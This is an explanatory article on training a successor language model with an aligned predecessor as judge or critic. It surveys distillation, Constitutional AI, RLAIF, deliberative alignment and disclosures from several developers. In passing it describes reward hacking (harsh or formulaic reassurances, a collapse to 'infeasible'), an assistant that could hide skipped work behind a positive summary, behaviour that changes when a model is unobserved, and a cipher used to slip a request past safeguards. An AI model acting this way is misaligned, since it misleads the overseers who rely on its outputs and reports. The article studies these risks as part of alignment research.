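# Using an aligned predecessor model as judge or critic when training its successor

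## What a predecessor can pass to its successor

An aligned predecessor is an AI model that its developer has trained, tested and judged to behave well, and that then helps to train the next model, its successor. When developers of large language models build a new generation, the new model starts without the old one's habits, such as turning down requests it should turn down and admitting when it is unsure. If the new model is larger or has a different architecture, the developer cannot simply copy the old model's parameters into it. The old model can still write text for training the new one, or assess text that the new one writes.

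A predecessor can give its successor responses to copy, or it can rank responses that already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses both methods. Its announcement *Claude's New Constitution* describes Claude using a written statement of principles to produce training data, including responses that follow the principles and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles. The choice between responses and rankings affects how much of the predecessor's good conduct and how many of its faults the successor inherits.

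Most of the relevant research is on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional form as a transfer of knowledge from a large, complex model to a smaller, more efficient one. A successor is often larger than its predecessor, so results from distillation may not apply.

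### How training shapes conduct

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training with human feedback. Repeating this prediction produces an answer. Pretraining trains the model to make these predictions on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common in its data.

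Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example conversations, usually counting only the assistant's side. The quantity that training tries to lower, the loss, is

loss = −Σₜ log p(uₜ | x, u₁ … uₜ₋₁)

This loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probability p that the model gives to each token u in the example answer, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens. A token that the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. When the predecessor wrote the example answers, this is the imitation loss. In a richer version, the successor learns to match the predecessor's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, including the tokens that the predecessor did not choose. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this version to earlier work on translation.

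Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. Researchers call the model in training a policy, which is a function that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is normally the whole answer. The policy writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

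Conduct has no natural score, so developers build one from preference pairs. A person or a model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, then learns to predict those picks. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the standard formula for the probability that answer a beats answer b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

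Training on the score alone would let the policy drift a long way in pursuit of reward. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

This is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Training maximizes the average reward r for the policy's answers y, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities p away from p₀, the probabilities of a frozen copy that the developer saved before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence measures that movement, and β sets how strongly it is penalized.

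Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective in *Lecture 6*. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes nine dishonest answers for every honest one, and honest answers score two points higher. Honest answers then rise from 10% of the total to 45% with β at 1, or to 86% with β at 0.5. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, so a judge's scores can only change how likely the successor is to give answers it could already produce.

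Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of two methods that come up repeatedly in the research, samples several answers to one prompt and normalizes each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores of 2, 3, 7 and 8 would become roughly −1.2, −0.8, +0.8 and +1.2, and every token in an answer gets that answer's normalized score. GRPO's standard form includes the KL penalty, although Lambert notes that many developers turn it off when they train models to reason.

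Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on stored preference pairs, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and β again limits the drift. Because only the gap between the two matters, the probability of both answers can fall, which shifts probability to answers outside the stored pairs.

### One request by five routes

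Suppose an employee writes to the predecessor: "I swapped two figures in a report that my manager has already sent to a client. Help me write an email that makes it look like the spreadsheet software did it." The predecessor declines to invent the excuse and offers to draft a short email that admits the error and gives the right figures. The developer wants the successor to do the same and has five ways to achieve this.

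| Route | Who writes the text | Who supplies the signal | What reaches the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Predecessor | Predecessor | A full answer |
| On-policy distillation | Successor | Predecessor | A probability for each token |
| Critique | Successor | Predecessor | A written comment or a revision |
| Judging | Successor | Predecessor | One preference bit per pair, or one score per answer |
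| Human feedback | Successor | A person | A human's choice |

**Imitation.** The successor receives the predecessor's whole answer and learns to reproduce it, including the refusal to lie, the offer of help, the tone, the length and any factual errors. But it has practised only continuing the predecessor's sentences, so if it opens with "Sure, here's an email", it is in a position that the examples never covered. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) identifies this mismatch between training and use as the problem that on-policy distillation addresses. In the classical theory of imitation learning, total error can grow with the square of the answer's length, compared with linear growth when the learner practises on its own attempts. Lambert treats this result as an analogy for language models and not a guarantee, because the theory assumes a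 simpler kind of error.

In **on-policy distillation**, the successor writes an answer and the predecessor assigns a probability to each token in it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster play, and this method to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. The grade for a token is the logarithm of the predecessor's probability minus the logarithm of the successor's. If the successor opens with "Sure" at 60% and the predecessor gives that word only 2%, the grade is −3.4, which pushes the successor strongly away from the word.

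The grades for the rest of the email may be much milder. Once "Sure, here's an email blaming the software" is on the page, the predecessor may assign the next words about the same probability as the successor does, which would put their grades close to zero even though the email is a lie. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) calls the signal "local" because it depends on the prediction at one point in the text and not on how the answer turns out. The most common variant, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, checks only the token that the successor picked at each point. Per-token grades also often require both models to split text into the same tokens, which a successor with a new architecture may not do. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) addresses this problem in distillation between model families.

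**Critique.** The successor drafts the dishonest email and the predecessor comments on it: "The second sentence blames the software for the user's own error. Keep the corrected figures and replace that sentence with an admission." The developer can use this comment to train the successor in two ways. The predecessor can revise the draft, and the developer then fine-tunes the successor on the revision, as in one stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Alternatively, the developer can compute the probabilities the successor gives to the words of its draft with and without the comment, and train it towards the probabilities it gives with the comment. Words that the comment makes less likely get a negative grade.

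Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this second method on mathematics problems, with a small model as the solver and a larger frozen one as the critic. Average accuracy was 35.8% with a step-by-step critique, 30.6% with a complete reference solution in the solver's context, and 19.7% with GRPO using a right-or-wrong score. Training with the reference solution discouraged the solver's wording nearly everywhere, even in correct steps, because another derivation phrases things differently. Training with the critique focused on the faulty step, but only when the critic copied the correct steps word for word instead of just remarking that they were correct. The test set had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best checkpoint on it, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Their critic also saw the reference solution, whereas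 a predecessor that comments on honesty has no answer key.

**Judging.** The successor writes two answers: A is the email blaming the software, and B declines and offers an honest draft. The predecessor, perhaps with a constitution to apply, returns "B", which carries at most one bit of information. The predecessor may have reasoned for a page before deciding, but in plain judging none of that reasoning enters the successor's training. It would also have returned "B" if it had preferred that answer for being shorter or more polite. A reward model or the successor can pick out the pattern only from many pairs in which honesty keeps winning while length and politeness vary. Lambert reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. If the predecessor instead scores each answer, say 2 out of 10 for A and 8 for B, the successor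 learns how far apart they are but still not why.

**Human feedback.** A human annotator reads A and B and picks one, without the predecessor's involvement. Training then proceeds the same way as with a model's verdict. The choice reflects how the annotator interprets the developer's instructions, and a hurried annotator might pick A because it does what the user asked.

Developers can combine these. Anthropic describes aligning Claude through training on synthetic documents, fine-tuning on high-quality responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in various environments.

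### Fidelity and flaw inheritance

Fidelity is how much of the predecessor's intended conduct the successor shows, including in situations outside its training. Repeating the spreadsheet request would be a poor test, because the successor could have learned the right answer to that request without learning the conduct behind it. A better test would check whether the successor refuses to help a nurse alter a medication record, or how it reports on a task it botched.

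Flaw inheritance occurs when a predecessor passes its unwanted traits or errors to its successor. For example, an honest predecessor might pad its answers with apologies and wrongly believe that the law requires employees to report every mistake within a day. A successor trained to imitate its text learns both faults along with the honesty. Imitation leads to both high fidelity and high inheritance because the successor copies everything in the text.

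Under judging, the successor writes its own answers, so it picks up the predecessor's padding only if the predecessor also scores padded answers higher. In that case the result could be worse than under imitation, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing towards whatever earns a higher score and may lead the successor to pad more than the predecessor does. The predecessor will not mark the successor down for repeating its false belief about the law, and may mark it down for getting the law right. Judging therefore passes on faults in how the predecessor assesses answers, but not faults that affect only how it writes. It can still convey the predecessor's judgments poorly. From "B beats A" a successor might learn to refuse all questions about employers, which would satisfy the judge on this prompt without reflecting why B was better.

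Human verdicts cannot pass on errors peculiar to the predecessor, but they also do not steer the successor toward the predecessor's conduct. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while preference data from models has little noise but more bias. More data helps to average out noise, but it does not reduce a bias that points the same way in every verdict, as a flaw inherited from the judge would.

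Inheritance is also hard to measure. Some experiments have found that traits can pass between models through training data that shows no visible sign of them, a phenomenon called subliminal learning, so a developer cannot rule out inheritance by reading the data carefully. Finding the same fault in both models does not prove inheritance, since each may have picked it up from similar pretraining text. To attribute a fault to the predecessor's involvement, a developer has to compare the successor with an otherwise identical model trained without the predecessor.

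## The case for the predecessor as judge

Assessing an answer often takes less skill than writing one. In the spreadsheet example, the predecessor only has to identify which email admits the mistake and which blames the software. It could choose correctly even if its own emails were clumsy. If this is true in general, an older model can keep judging successors whose work it could not produce itself.

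Mathematics offers a way to test this because researchers can check the results against known answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model solved 72.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, before reinforcement learning and 72.8% after training on random rewards. Training on the verdicts of a judge without reference answers raised the score to 75.5%. A second judge, designed to express how sure it was, raised it to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% achieved with an answer key. On harder competition problems from 2025, the answer key did slightly better, at 13.1% against 10.8% for the second judge. A careful judge can find a mathematical error in the written solution, but some bad conduct doesn't appear in the text being judged. For example, a judge that sees only an assistant's positive summary of a task cannot tell that the assistant skipped half of it.

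Supporters also argue that the successor keeps its own abilities. Suppose the successor writes much better code than the predecessor. Training it to imitate the predecessor's programs would teach it to write worse code, whereas a judge that assesses only the honesty of its comments gives it no reason to program differently.

The standard is also written down, and the developer can edit it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a short list of principles with the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF normally uses. Nobody can read that many labels and summarize what they teach a model. With written principles, the developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence and running the judge again, instead of collecting new labels.

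Rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt, take this further. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tests them against simpler judges that give each answer a single score from 1 to 10. Under one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, a model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with weights of 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A rubric for the spreadsheet request might give 5 points for admitting the error and 3 for supplying the right figures, and deduct 2 for blaming the software. An email with the right figures would then earn 8 points if it was honest and 1 if it blamed the software. A developer who thinks a dishonest email should never earn a positive score can see the problem and change the weights.

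Finally, the two models do not need to share an architecture. A judge only reads finished text, so it avoids the token mismatch that complicates on-policy distillation. The judge can also be much smaller or larger than the model it assesses.

For this kind of supervision, Bai and colleagues require the supervisor to keep pace in capability with the model it supervises and to remain aligned with the developer's goals. A predecessor's capability is fixed when its training ends, so a wider gap between generations makes the first requirement harder to meet.

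### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful answers. They began with an assistant that they had trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters.

The first stage used critique and revision. Bai and colleagues gathered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. After the helpful assistant answered each prompt, the researchers asked it to criticize its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time. In one example, the assistant first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi. When asked to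 criticize that answer, it noted the invasion of privacy, and in its rewrite it advised against the plan.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions made smaller changes. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for the larger models, skipping them made little difference to how harmless the revisions were. Later work makes more use of critique itself as a training signal.

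Next, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts. After this step, the model produced some reasonable answers that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, acting as the judge, then read the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to each answer as labels. These worked much better than labels that only recorded the winner, probably because the feedback model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

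In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It then nearly always gave the option it had argued for a probability close to 100%, so the researchers limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the logistic formula for preferences, a label of 99% trains the preference model to score one answer 4.6 points above the other, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the final assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

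Bai and colleagues then trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people. They used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to produce the final assistant. People also wrote the principles and worked examples in the feedback model's prompt.

Crowdworkers compared the result with ordinary RLHF by holding conversations in which two models replied at each turn and picking the better reply. They made 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI labels were rated more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. They were also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier assistants often gave stock refusals.

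The comparison favored the AI labels in two ways. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless. The people who supplied the older human labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness, so the human-labeled assistant was tested on a different standard from the one it had learned. The AI-labeled assistant also started reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on revised answers, while the human-labeled one started from a plain pretrained model. Part of the advantage may come from these differences rather than from having a model do the labeling. Even so, the mismatch in standards illustrates the argument about editing. Correcting the older human labels would have meant collecting them again, but when the researchers found that their own assistant was too harsh or accusatory, they rewrote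 the principles.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model can inherit good conduct from its judge, because neither judge had been aligned in that sense. The main version used a plain pretrained model for feedback, and the version with step-by-step reasoning used the assistant trained only for helpfulness. The standard of harmlessness came from the principles and from what the models had learned in pretraining about words such as "ethical". An aligned predecessor might apply the same principles with better judgment, particularly where they are vague or conflict, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

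"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether models can recognize better conduct. On 438 pairs of answers, 217 of them written to be difficult, large pretrained models that reasoned before choosing came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models.

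Bai and colleagues also reported that, with too much training, their assistants became overly harsh or added the same reassurance to most answers to harmful prompts, telling users that they were valued and cared for. This is an early example of reward hacking. The researchers warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems whose behavior people have barely observed.

### AI labels against human labels

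In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison, changing only who labeled the preferences. The human labels came from existing datasets. The AI labels came from the large version of PaLM 2, which had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. The models in training and the reward models were the extra-small version.

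The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless replies. For each pair of answers, the labeler could explain its reasoning before choosing "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. Because language models tend to favor an answer for its position, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its label is 60%.

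Human evaluators then ranked answers from the finished models. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred over baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred over baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred over human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labels from a same-size model preferred over baseline | 68% | Not tested |
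| Direct scoring preferred over baseline | 74% | 66% |
| Direct scoring preferred over same-size labels | 60% | Not tested |

AI labels and human labels produced models of about the same quality on summaries and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated answers individually and judged 64% of the baseline's harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. Models trained on either kind of label wrote longer answers than the baseline, which can sway evaluators, but the trained models still beat the baseline when the researchers controlled for length.

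Even with the best instructions, the labeler matched the original annotators' choices in only about 72% of the harmlessness pairs, yet new evaluators found the resulting model safer. Matching an existing set of human labels is therefore an imperfect measure of a judge. On summaries, the labeler matched people 78% of the time, while human annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured the labeler only on pairs where the annotator had felt confident.

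In most of these runs the labeler was much larger than the model it helped to train, whereas a predecessor is typically smaller than its successor. One run came closer to a typical succession, with an extra-small labeler the same size as the model it helped to train. That labeler matched human choices on summaries only 62.7% of the time, but evaluators still preferred the model trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. The difference from the 71% achieved with the large labeler was not statistically significant. A reward model can apparently learn a useful pattern from quite unreliable labels, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. Accuracy still helps, since in a separate test of two models, the one trained on labels closer to human choices won significantly more often.

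Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In the usual process, the reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers change. In direct scoring, the judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s(y | x) = Σᵢ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

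Here P(i | y, x) is the probability the judge assigns to rating i for answer y to prompt x. If the judge assigns 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

Evaluators preferred direct scoring to same-size labels in 60% of comparisons. On helpful dialogue, the judge was exactly the same model as the policy before training, and the trained policy won 66% of comparisons against that model. This is good evidence that a model can judge better than it writes, at least on this task. However, the judge has to run on every answer the policy produces, whereas a large labeler can label a dataset once. Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model here to save computing power.

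*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a more recent test on everyday requests to chatbots. Training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with another copy of itself as judge raised its score on a creative writing benchmark from 33.3 to 61.9. A conventional reward model of the same size raised it to 50.9, but that model was built on a different base model, Llama 3.1, so the gap may not come entirely from the method. The benchmark also uses a model as its grader, which could favor answers that appeal to models.

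Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at $1 or more and that of an AI label at less than one cent. At those prices, labeling the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $183,000 with people and less than $2,000 with a model.

Lee and colleagues show that a model can stand in for annotators when the goal is to produce answers that people like or consider harmless. They did not study whether the judge's values passed to the trained model. Studying that would require training models with at least two judges that have different values but the same instructions, then testing those models in situations outside the training data. An evaluator reading a single reply cannot tell whether a model would stay honest under pressure, or behave the same way when it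 believes nobody is checking. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases could pass into its labels and then grow during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Giving the judge the policy

OpenAI also relied less on human labels for safety in the same period. Its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents its method as one way to use the company's own AI to make AI safer. OpenAI went further with the o1 series, its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

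OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes training these models on the text of the company's safety policies. The researchers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They add the relevant policy to its instructions and collect its answers, including reasoning that refers to the policy. A judge that is also given the policy filters out poor answers. The researchers then delete the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the model's new answers against the policy.

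Guan and colleagues argue that deliberative alignment corrects a weakness in Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels, but the model never sees the principles and has to infer them from verdicts. A model trained with deliberative alignment can reason about the policy in cases that the training examples did not cover. In one example, a user disguises a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. The model decodes it in its reasoning, considers the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

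OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports good performance on safety problems unlike those in training. But these results do not isolate the effect of the judge's scores, because the model also learned by imitating reasoning that it had produced with the policy in its context. OpenAI does not name the judge model in its announcement, so it is also unclear whether an earlier model supervised a later one.

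### Who judges whom now

Anthropic has used forms of Constitutional AI on its Claude models since 2023. Its January 2026 statement that Claude's rankings can help to train future versions is the most direct public description of a predecessor acting as judge for its successor. Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for feedback while writing the constitution, which gives them some influence over the standard as well as its application. However, Anthropic says only that such data "can be used" for training. It does not say which Claude model ranked responses for which successor, how many rankings it used, or whether it trained a reward model on them.

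Developers that release their models' weights tend to be more specific. The clearest example of one generation judging the next is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the last stage of training its largest Qwen3 models, Alibaba gave the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a reference answer for certain prompts and had it score the new models' answers against that reference. Alibaba used these scores as rewards, so a smaller predecessor with a different architecture helped train a more capable successor. The older model has 72 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, while the largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion and uses a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of them for each token.

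The Qwen3 case still doesn't show how well a predecessor's values carry over. The older model had a reference answer, so it had to check for agreement more than exercise its own judgment. Other rewards in the same stage came from fixed rules and from a reward model trained on human preferences. Earlier models also shaped Qwen3 in other ways. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct selected training questions, and QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, wrote answers for Qwen3 to imitate. Any habit Qwen3 shares with its predecessors could have come from any of these sources.

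According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA made its judge by training another company's model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba, with GRPO to compare answers. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. NVIDIA prefers this kind of judge to a conventional reward model, arguing that it handles unfamiliar answers better and is harder to exploit.

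The model NVIDIA was training has a noticeably different design from the judge. The Nemotron 3 family combines the usual transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a compressed running record of earlier text instead of looking back at every token (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). The judge needed no special adaptation to this design. NVIDIA used the same judge again for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), comparing every possible pair among the model's answers to a prompt. This gives a more reliable ranking, but the computation grows quickly with the number of answers, since 16 answers make 120 pairs. NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards to favor shorter answers of equal quality.

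*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, a Southeast Asian online retailer, trained a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters using a much smaller judge, built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from a DeepSeek model's outputs. Where a reference answer exists, the larger model gets a reward of 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. A reference makes judging easier, so this does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model could assess a much larger model without a reference.

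For tasks without a simple right answer, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with the model in training, which grades its own answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading, and DeepSeek says this requires little human annotation. This judge never falls behind the model it assesses, because they are the same model. But it provides no fixed standard from an earlier generation, so if the model's values drift during training, its grading could drift with them.

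DeepSeek trains several specialist models this way and then combines them into one. It used reinforcement learning for the combining step in its previous version, but has since replaced it with on-policy distillation from the specialists. DeepSeek therefore chose a form of imitation when it could have used the specialists as judges. However, the specialists and the final model belong to the same generation, which avoids the mismatches in tokens and architecture that make judging attractive between generations.

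These disclosures show that judging across generations, companies and architectures is practical at full scale, but they reveal less about conduct. Alibaba and Shopee describe judges that compare answers with a reference, and NVIDIA describes one that rates helpfulness. None of the three says it chose its judge for good values that the next model should share. Anthropic describes that aim but publishes the least about how the judging works. Lambert notes a similar gap between published research and the practices of leading companies, which still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a Claude model's conduct comes from an earlier Claude's rankings and how much from human preferences, imitation or other training.

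## The case for the predecessor as critic

A predecessor that compares two drafts of the spreadsheet email may work out which sentence misleads the client and how to fix it. It can pass this information on in a written comment, but not in a verdict alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places such comments between scores, which carry very little information, and full demonstrations, which are costly to collect.

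Scores are least useful when the successor keeps failing, whereas feedback with content can lead it to answers that it would almost never reach alone. GRPO trains on differences in score within a group of answers, so a prompt on which every answer scores zero provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports that training models with GRPO on 738 very hard mathematics problems left every test result unchanged. The paper's own method, with reference solutions supplied as feedback, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2025 competition from 50.3% to 55.3%.

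### How a comment changes the weights

A model can often improve its answer as soon as it has a comment in its prompt. Users won't supply comments, though, so training has to move the improvement into the model's parameters. Song and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The critic reads the answer and writes a comment of fewer than 200 words.
3. The model answers again with its first attempt and the comment in view, under instructions to write a fresh solution that mentions neither.
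4. The training algorithm pairs the second answer with the original prompt alone and adjusts the parameters according to how good that answer was.

The adjustment is

update = (R(y₂) − R̄₁) · ∇ log p(y₂ | x)

Here x is the original prompt, y₂ is the second answer, R(y₂) is its score, and R̄₁ is the average score of the model's first answers to x. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y₂ more likely when the model sees only x.

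In one example, the task was to find the shortest path through a grid of open and blocked cells. The model moved one cell to the right, treated every way down as blocked, and answered "infeasible". The critic replied that the cell below was open and traced the route from there. On its second attempt, the model gave the correct answer, "right, down, down, down".

Suppose the model had tried this puzzle eight times and succeeded twice, for an average score of 0.25. The corrected answer scores 1, so its weight is 0.75, and training makes it more likely as a response to the puzzle alone. A revision that was still wrong would get a weight of −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight first attempts had failed, a correct revision would get the full weight of 1, while GRPO would have had no learning signal. Song and colleagues saw this happen with GRPO, where the model came to answer "infeasible"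 for every grid.

Comparing the second answers with the first matters because GRPO would normally compare them with one another. If comments raised the second answers' success rate to 95%, about two-thirds of groups of eight would be entirely correct. Every weight in those groups would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from them even though the comments were good.

Song and colleagues also tested a method that combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critic's comment from the prompt and the answer. After training, the model can criticize its own drafts. This would appeal to a developer who wants to pass on a predecessor's judgment as well as its corrections, although the successor would also learn to repeat the predecessor's mistaken criticisms.

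### How much the comments help

The model in training was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The table shows results on the first attempt, without any comment. In the logic puzzle, the model must work out which speakers always lie. Writing is scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, score only | Training on second answers | Predicting comments |
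|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| General writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are much larger on the puzzles than in mathematics, which Song and colleagues attribute to the training and test puzzles being very similar. By contrast, the model improved at general writing even though it had trained only on stories. Models graded the writing, so those scores depend on the graders' preferences.

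Two further tests help explain the gains. In the first, the researchers showed the model comments during training but used ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzle was 35.2%, no better than with scores alone, because it had learned to use comments but not to answer well without them. In the second, they replaced each comment with just a statement of whether the previous answer was correct. Training on second answers then worked noticeably less well on both the logic puzzle and MATH500, so the content of the comments added to whatever the model gained from trying again.

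Kara and Ersoy skipped the second answer and graded the words of the first. They found that the results depend heavily on how the critic writes. When the critic quoted a mistaken step in full and then corrected it, the mistaken words received positive grades. Kara and Ersoy suspect the model was copying text from its prompt, and that this outweighed the correction that followed. The comments that worked gave the correct step in place of the mistaken one. A developer would therefore have to test a predecessor's comments for their effect on training as well as their accuracy.

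*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares real comments with placebo comments written about a different problem. When its prompt included a relevant comment, the model lowered its probabilities at the errors and moved probability toward phrases that begin a self-correction. It did not do this when the prompt included only the correct solution. The model's own comments produced most of the improvement over GRPO that the experiment's ideal comments did. This is encouraging for a predecessor that is no stronger than its successor, but the model could consult the correct solution while writing its comments.

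### Between judging and imitation

How much a successor copies from its critic depends on what the critic writes. A comment of "incorrect" gives the successor only a verdict. At the other extreme, the critic in the grid puzzle traced the whole route, so the model had little to do except write it down. When Kara and Ersoy's solver ran out of space before reaching an answer, their critic also wrote a complete solution, and the resulting grades looked like those from training with a reference solution.

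Most useful comments give the successor more guidance than a score but stop short of a full rewrite. For the spreadsheet email, the predecessor could write "Replace the second sentence with an admission." The successor then knows what to change but chooses the wording itself, so it has less opportunity to pick up the predecessor's long apologies than if it copied a finished email.

However, the predecessor's habits can still reach the successor through the step that converts comments into probabilities. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles: a judge writes the comment, a teacher reads it and assigns probabilities to the student's next words, and the student learns from those probabilities. The teacher has its own preferences about phrasing and formatting, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities directly will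 learn those too, even if the comment never mentioned them. The paper supports this with earlier research and does not measure in its own experiments how much the student picks up unrelated preferences.

Their remedy is to ask the teacher for its probabilities twice, with and without the comment, and to use only the difference. If a word's probability moves from p₀ to p₁ when the teacher sees the comment, its score is

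S = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rises, or (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it falls

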